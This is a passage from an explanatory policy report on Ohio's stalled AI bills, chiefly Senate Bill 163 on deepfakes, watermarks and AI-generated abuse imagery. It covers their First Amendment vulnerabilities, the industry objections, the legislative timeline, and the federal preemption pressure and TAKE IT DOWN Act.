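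In *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to California's requirement that licensed pregnancy clinics provide a notice about state-funded services, including abortion. The Court said that laws dictating the content of speech normally face strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show that its law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A requirement to put a visible mark on every AI image and video would have trouble passing that test, because requiring labels only on realistic images, or only on those presented as genuine, would restrict less speech.

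Hidden data would be easier to defend than a visible watermark, since it leaves the picture as the artist made it. Evans reports in *Tech group pushes back on AI identity fraud restrictions* that Blessing amended Senate Bill 163 in June 2025 to define a watermark as data embedded in the AI product. The version that passed the Senate made the watermark visible again, so only the separate provenance requirement would be easier to defend on that ground.

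Even the bill's ban on deceiving people about the authenticity of fully AI-generated content is not certain to survive. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, and a majority of the justices rejected the idea that a statement loses First Amendment protection just because it is false. The ban requires intent to deceive, but not that the deception harm anyone or benefit the deceiver.

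### Replicas and reputation

The bans on using a replica for fraud or child enticement are fairly easy to defend, because the First Amendment does not protect speech that is part of such crimes. The ban on sexual replicas of adults has some support in rulings by the highest courts of Illinois, Minnesota and Vermont, which upheld laws against sharing real intimate images without consent, mainly on privacy grounds. A fake reveals nothing private, but it can humiliate the person in much the same way. The bill makes no exception for satire or news, so a realistic nude made to mock a politician would be a difficult case.

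The reputation offense, which requires only an intent to do damage, is much more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge. The voice or image must appear authentic, so the offense probably excludes obvious parody. But the text does not require the replica's message to be false. A campaign that used a cloned voice to read out an opponent's real emails, hoping to embarrass him, could commit a felony. So could a television station that replayed a deepfake to expose its maker, since the station would be using a replica to damage the maker's reputation. The offense does not require anyone to be fooled or harmed, and a disclaimer is not a defense.

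In *Garrison v. Louisiana* (1964), the Supreme Court rejected a law with a similar flaw. Louisiana's criminal libel statute punished even true statements if the speaker made them out of ill will. The Court held that when people criticize public officials' conduct, a state can punish only false statements that the speaker knew were false or made with reckless disregard for the truth, even if the speaker meant to do harm.

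Ohio has already lost a case over a law with that safeguard. During the 2010 campaign, according to the ACLU of Ohio, the anti-abortion group Susan B. Anthony List told voters that Representative Steven Driehaus had voted for federal funding of abortion by supporting the Affordable Care Act. He complained to the state elections commission that this was false. In *Susan B. Anthony List, et al. v. Driehaus, et al* (2016), the Sixth Circuit struck down the state law at issue, even though it covered only statements that the speaker knew to be false or made recklessly. The National Law Review's *Sixth Circuit Strikes Down Ohio Political False-Statements Laws* (2016) notes that the judges applied *Alvarez*. Jones Day, which represented the group, adds in *Advocacy groups obtain Sixth Circuit decision* (2016) that the judges considered the law a restriction on core political speech.

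Ohio could try to distinguish that case. Its campaign law punished false claims, which an opponent can answer, while a deepfake is fabricated evidence that the opponent said something. Voters may find a denial less convincing than a recording, and the state has a good reason to prevent impersonation. This argument would help if the offense covered only deception, but as written it also covers true messages.

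The closest test of a deepfake law was *Kohls v. Bonta*, in California. Christopher Kohls had made a parody campaign ad with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice. He challenged AB 2839, which banned certain deceptive election material and required labels on satire. Judge John Mendez blocked enforcement on October 2, 2024, according to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in Ohio*. He found that the law was not narrowly tailored and that its required label would have filled Kohls's whole screen. In August 2025 he struck the law down under the First Amendment.

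Mendez also ruled against a companion law, AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label election deepfakes. He relied on Section 230, the federal statute that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. That ruling therefore matters less for Ohio's offenses, which target the people who make or use replicas.

The *Kohls* rulings suggest how the House bills would fare, though they don't bind courts in Ohio. House Bill 410 of 2024 was the most vulnerable because it would have banned election deepfakes in the last 90 days even if they carried a disclosure. Ballotpedia counted 29 states with laws on political deepfakes in March 2026, and only three had pre-election bans with no exception for disclosure. House Bill 362 is safer because it requires only disclosure and exempts satire. House Bill 185 is easier to defend than Senate Bill 163's reputation offense because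 it requires a falsehood and an intent to harm. But its required disclaimer on political advertisements could still face strict scrutiny.

### Who has objected

No witness is on record as raising a free-speech objection to either Senate bill. The industry group TechNet is the only opponent on the witness lists in the Ohio House of Representatives' *Senate Bill 217* and *Senate Bill 163*. Evans reported that TechNet's 2025 objections concerned companies' liability for their users, private lawsuits, and watermarks that are "rigid" and "easily removed". TechNet raised the ease of removal as a criticism of the technology, but a court might find it relevant because a label that is easy to remove does little to prevent deception.

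Kevin Shimp of the Ohio Chamber of Commerce came closer to a free-speech objection when he warned that the bill would criminalize conduct that is legal without AI, according to Mahoning Matters' *The question of who has standing to sue*. But he was arguing against private lawsuits and did not cite the First Amendment. The bill's definition of a replica would also cover a photograph altered by hand, so it is not limited to AI.

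Blessing's reported replies are about lawsuits and the attorney general's power, not the constitutional questions. The sponsors came closest to answering those questions in the text, which by May 2026 required either an identifiable person or obscenity. They made no comparable change to the reputation offense.

A lawsuit is still possible despite the silence in committee. NetChoice, a trade association for online platforms, challenged Ohio's 2023 law requiring parental consent before children under 16 could open social media accounts. In April 2025 a federal judge permanently blocked the law on First Amendment grounds, and the state appealed. DeWine's proposed parental controls would restrict children less, because parents could switch them off, but companies could still argue that the state was limiting minors' access to lawful speech by default.

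## What has passed, and what has held up the rest?

Ohio has not enacted any of these bills. Senate Bill 163 came closest, passing the Senate 30 to 0 in May 2026, but it reached the House only about two weeks before lawmakers left for the summer. DeWine has signed one smaller AI measure, a provision of the 2025 state budget that requires schools to adopt policies on AI.

### Hearings and votes

Senate Bill 217 had three hearings in the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' record, but never got out of committee. Blessing and Johnson presented it on April 10, 2024, the day of DeWine's address that year. Yost and other supporters testified on May 22. The last hearing was on December 4, less than a month before the session ended, and TechNet testified against the bill.

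Blessing and Johnson introduced Senate Bill 163 much earlier in the next session, on April 1, 2025. The Ohio Senate's *Senate Bill 163 Committee Activity* lists hearings on April 9, May 7 and June 18 of that year, and no more for over eight months. The committee took the bill up again on March 4, 2026, six days before DeWine asked for a law like it, so his speech cannot have restarted the hearings.

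Two more hearings followed on March 25 and May 13. FastDemocracy's *Regards AI images, simulated child porn, replica identity fraud* lists a seventh hearing on May 20, at which three private citizens spoke for the bill. The committee approved a rewritten version that day, and the full Senate passed it. The bill's 19 cosponsors include Democrats and Republicans, among them the committee's chairman, Nathan Manning.

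Senate Bill 163 went to the House Technology and Innovation Committee on May 27, according to the Ohio Senate's *Senate Bill 163 Status*. Johnson said in the Ohio Senate's news release that he looked forward to "quick passage in the House". The committee heard from him and Blessing on June 2, and the Ohio House's record showed no further hearing as of August. Lawmakers spent their last two days before the break passing as many bills as they could, Trau (2026) reported on June 11 in *Here's what passed before Ohio lawmakers went on summer recess*. By then, Senate Bill 163 had not had a House hearing for supporters or opponents.

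The House's own bills have done no better. House Bills 367 and 410 died at the end of 2024. The film industry's trade association opposed House Bill 185, the current bill on malicious deepfakes, at a September 2025 hearing, according to the Ohio Legislature's record. In February, the Statehouse News Bureau's *AI in high schools, in identity theft and in porn among bills* (2026) described House Bill 524, on chatbots and self-harm, as one of several AI bills nowhere near passage. House Bill 813, which would require watermarks and make AI systems disclose that they are not human, was still in committee in August 2026.

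### What the leaders said

DeWine's AI requests drew applause in March 2026, but House Speaker Matt Huffman said there would be no quick fix, according to WYSU's *Ohio lawmakers mixed on Gov. DeWine’s final State of the State* (2026). He also questioned whether the state had the constitutional authority to require parental controls on cellphones, though this doubt was not about the ban on abuse imagery.

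Huffman said more generally in WCPO's *Why Ohio doesn't have any artificial intelligence regulations* that lawmakers found it hard to "wrap our heads" around what they could usefully do. Senate President Rob McColley told the station he wanted to make AI-generated pornographic material illegal and put it "on par with" dealing in other obscene material and child pornography, but said the committees needed time to do their work.

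So neither leader opposed the ban on abuse imagery. The bill's other provisions caused more trouble, especially the one that lets private citizens sue.

### The dispute over lawsuits

In *The question of who has standing to sue is holding up Ohio*, Evans (2026) attributed the delay to the private right of action, which two business groups had criticized at the March 25 hearing. Both appeared as "interested parties", not opponents, and no group had publicly opposed a ban on AI-generated abuse imagery.

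Kevin Shimp of the Ohio Chamber of Commerce praised the bill's aims but argued that private lawsuits over such a new technology could slow economic growth and make the civil courts less predictable. He also warned that someone might break the law through "unfamiliarity with a product". This objection is weak against the rule on removing watermarks, which covers only people who act knowingly and with intent to deceive. It applies better to the duties on developers, since a small company could fail to add a label without knowing that Ohio required one.

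Tony Long of the Ohio Alliance for Civil Justice, a business-backed group that campaigns against "lawsuit abuse", gave the example of owning a tire shop with AI-generated content on its website. A competitor pays a hacker to remove the watermarks, then sues the shop, gets access to its business records and wins a settlement. The example doesn't match the bill's terms very well, because the hacker would be the violator and the shop would be a victim. But the shop might still have to pay a lawyer to show that, and some defendants would rather settle.

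Both men wanted the attorney general to be the main enforcer. TechNet, whose members include large AI companies, had asked in June 2025 for the attorney general to have "sole enforcement" authority, according to Evans.

Blessing replied that removing private lawsuits "guts the bill". He worried about regulatory capture, in which an industry gains influence over the officials who are supposed to police it. In March 2026 he said that attorneys general have to run for election and can take donations from big technology companies, and that they could then help those donors by doing "literally nothing". He argued that private plaintiffs have no such conflict of interest.

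He was blunter in a February interview with the Statehouse News Bureau, saying that "the tech industry does not want to be regulated". That fairly describes the industry's position on lawsuits but exaggerates its position on labels. TechNet supported tools for tracing where content came from and objected mainly to the method the bill prescribed.

The dispute over lawsuits may not have been what held up the bill. Manning told Evans that he did not know whether committee members cared enough about the issue to block the bill. The Senate passed it eight weeks after the March hearing, with a compromise on lawsuits, which suggests that the dispute mattered that spring. The dispute explains the long gap before March less well, because only TechNet had testified against the bill by then, and its objections went well beyond lawsuits.

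### What the industry got

Industry groups had set out most of their demands two years earlier, in the Computer & Communications Industry Association's (CCIA) *Joint Opposition Testimony for OH SB 217* (2024). TechNet and four other groups also signed the letter, including NetChoice, which sued Ohio over its social media law. In the letter, the groups raised practical objections and did not mention the First Amendment.

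They mainly objected that the watermark rule was far too broad. They wrote that, read literally, it would apply to delivery routes, resumes and the analytics in football broadcasts. They warned that people would learn to ignore labels that appeared everywhere, as many do with cookie notices on European websites. They also said that voice assistants could not watermark their answers and that a large language model could not watermark text. The claim about text was too strong, since Google DeepMind published a working method later that year.

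The groups got much of what they wanted in the May 2026 text, which narrowed the watermark rule but added the broader duty to include provenance data. The Senate did not include the exception they had requested for cases where labeling was not "technically feasible and commercially viable".

They also wanted users, not developers, to be liable for abuse imagery, unless a developer had made, adapted or promoted its software for that purpose. The Senate left this exemption out of the abuse-imagery offenses but did exempt developers from the replica offenses. That exemption is broader than the groups' wording because it also covers software made for abuse.

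Another request was to exempt people who share deepfakes to detect fraud or improve cybersecurity. The 2026 text has only a narrow defense for law enforcement. Most fraud researchers probably wouldn't need an exemption, because the offenses on fraud and reputation require a harmful purpose.

The Senate compromised on lawsuits by giving the attorney general six months to act first. This partly answers Blessing's concern, because an attorney general can no longer block a case indefinitely by doing nothing, though filing a weak case would still block it. The wait applies only to the bill's labeling rules, not to its identity fraud provisions. According to Fleeson and Keller, those provisions would let people sue anyone who unlawfully replicates their voice or likeness.

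The business groups got a delay but not exclusive enforcement by the attorney general. None of them testified at the last two Senate hearings, though they could still press for more in the House.

### Pressure from Washington

Shimp and Long also cited the Trump administration's AI policy framework, which urged Congress to override state AI laws. Evans pointed out that the framework had no legal force, but it gave opponents of the lawsuits another reason to ask Ohio to wait.

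Ohio lawmakers had resisted earlier attempts to stop states from regulating AI. In June 2025, members of both parties on the House technology committee asked Ohio's two US senators to oppose the federal budget bill's ban on state AI regulation, according to the Ohio House's *Rep. Cockley, House Tech & Innovation Committee Urge Ohio Senators to Oppose* (2025). The following month, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

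President Trump then signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, on December 11, 2025. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order also called for a proposed federal law to override state AI laws.

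The order says that the proposed federal law should not override otherwise lawful state child-safety protections. It does not expressly apply that exception to the task force or the broadband money, though the Justice Department seems very unlikely to sue Ohio over a ban on child sexual abuse material.

The ban DeWine requested in Senate Bill 163 is probably safe from federal pressure. The bill's watermark and provenance rules are more exposed because they regulate AI developers directly and apply to all kinds of content, most of it unrelated to children. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so even these rules would stand unless Congress or a court overrode them.

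Undeterred, Blessing told the March hearing that other states had passed AI laws and "it's been crickets from the White House". He said he was willing to "call their bluff", and that Ohio should defend its right to regulate AI, whichever party held the presidency. Congress had not settled the matter by the autumn. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported on September 28 that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the midterms concerned electricity costs.

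### The end of the session

In late 2025, the House Technology and Innovation Committee was reviewing about 15 AI measures, and its chairman, Republican Thaddeus Claggett, predicted that several would advance, according to the Ohio House's *Ohio legislators slam latest federal threat to curtail state AI laws*. Not all of the measures would restrict AI. One, which the Ohio Chamber of Commerce supported, would limit the power of state agencies and local governments to restrict the use of computing resources.

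A year later, eight AI bills were sitting in Claggett's committee. Ford (2026) reported in *Ohio AI regulations likely to stall as lawmakers approach December deadline* that major AI regulations were unlikely to pass before the end of the year. Trau had reported the same thing three days earlier, on November 9, but the two stories may not be independent, because Ford was relaying Ohio Capital Journal's reporting.

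Senate Bill 163 could still pass in the last weeks of the session. But a House amendment on private lawsuits would send it back to the Senate and reopen the dispute there, with little time left to settle it.

### The law in the meantime

Ballotpedia counted 46 states with laws on sexual deepfakes as of March 23, 2026, and Ohio was one of the four without one. Some of these laws cover abuse imagery of children and others cover intimate images of adults. Only 18 states had covered both. Senate Bill 163 would also cover both, so passing it would give Ohio broader coverage than most states.

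Until then, Ohio prosecutors have to rely on existing statutes, which may not cover images of invented children. The obscenity provision of the federal PROTECT Act gives federal prosecutors a clearer basis for such cases.

The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed on May 19, 2025, also makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or to threaten to do so. It covers realistic AI fakes as well as real photographs. The maximum prison sentence for publishing an image is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor. When the victim is a minor, prosecutors must show that the offender meant to humiliate, harass or otherwise abuse the child, or to arouse someone sexually.

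Since May 19, 2026, the act has also required online platforms that host users' content to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim, and to make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these requirements, which do much of what the takedown rule in Senate Bill 217 would have done. Victims can contact the platform directly, without waiting for the attorney general to send a notice.

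A student who posts a fake nude of a classmate could already face federal charges, and the classmate can demand that the platform take the picture down. But the federal act does not punish someone who makes such an image and keeps it private, and it does not cover images of children who do not exist. County prosecutors cannot bring charges under it, so enforcement depends on federal prosecutors taking up cases that would usually be local.
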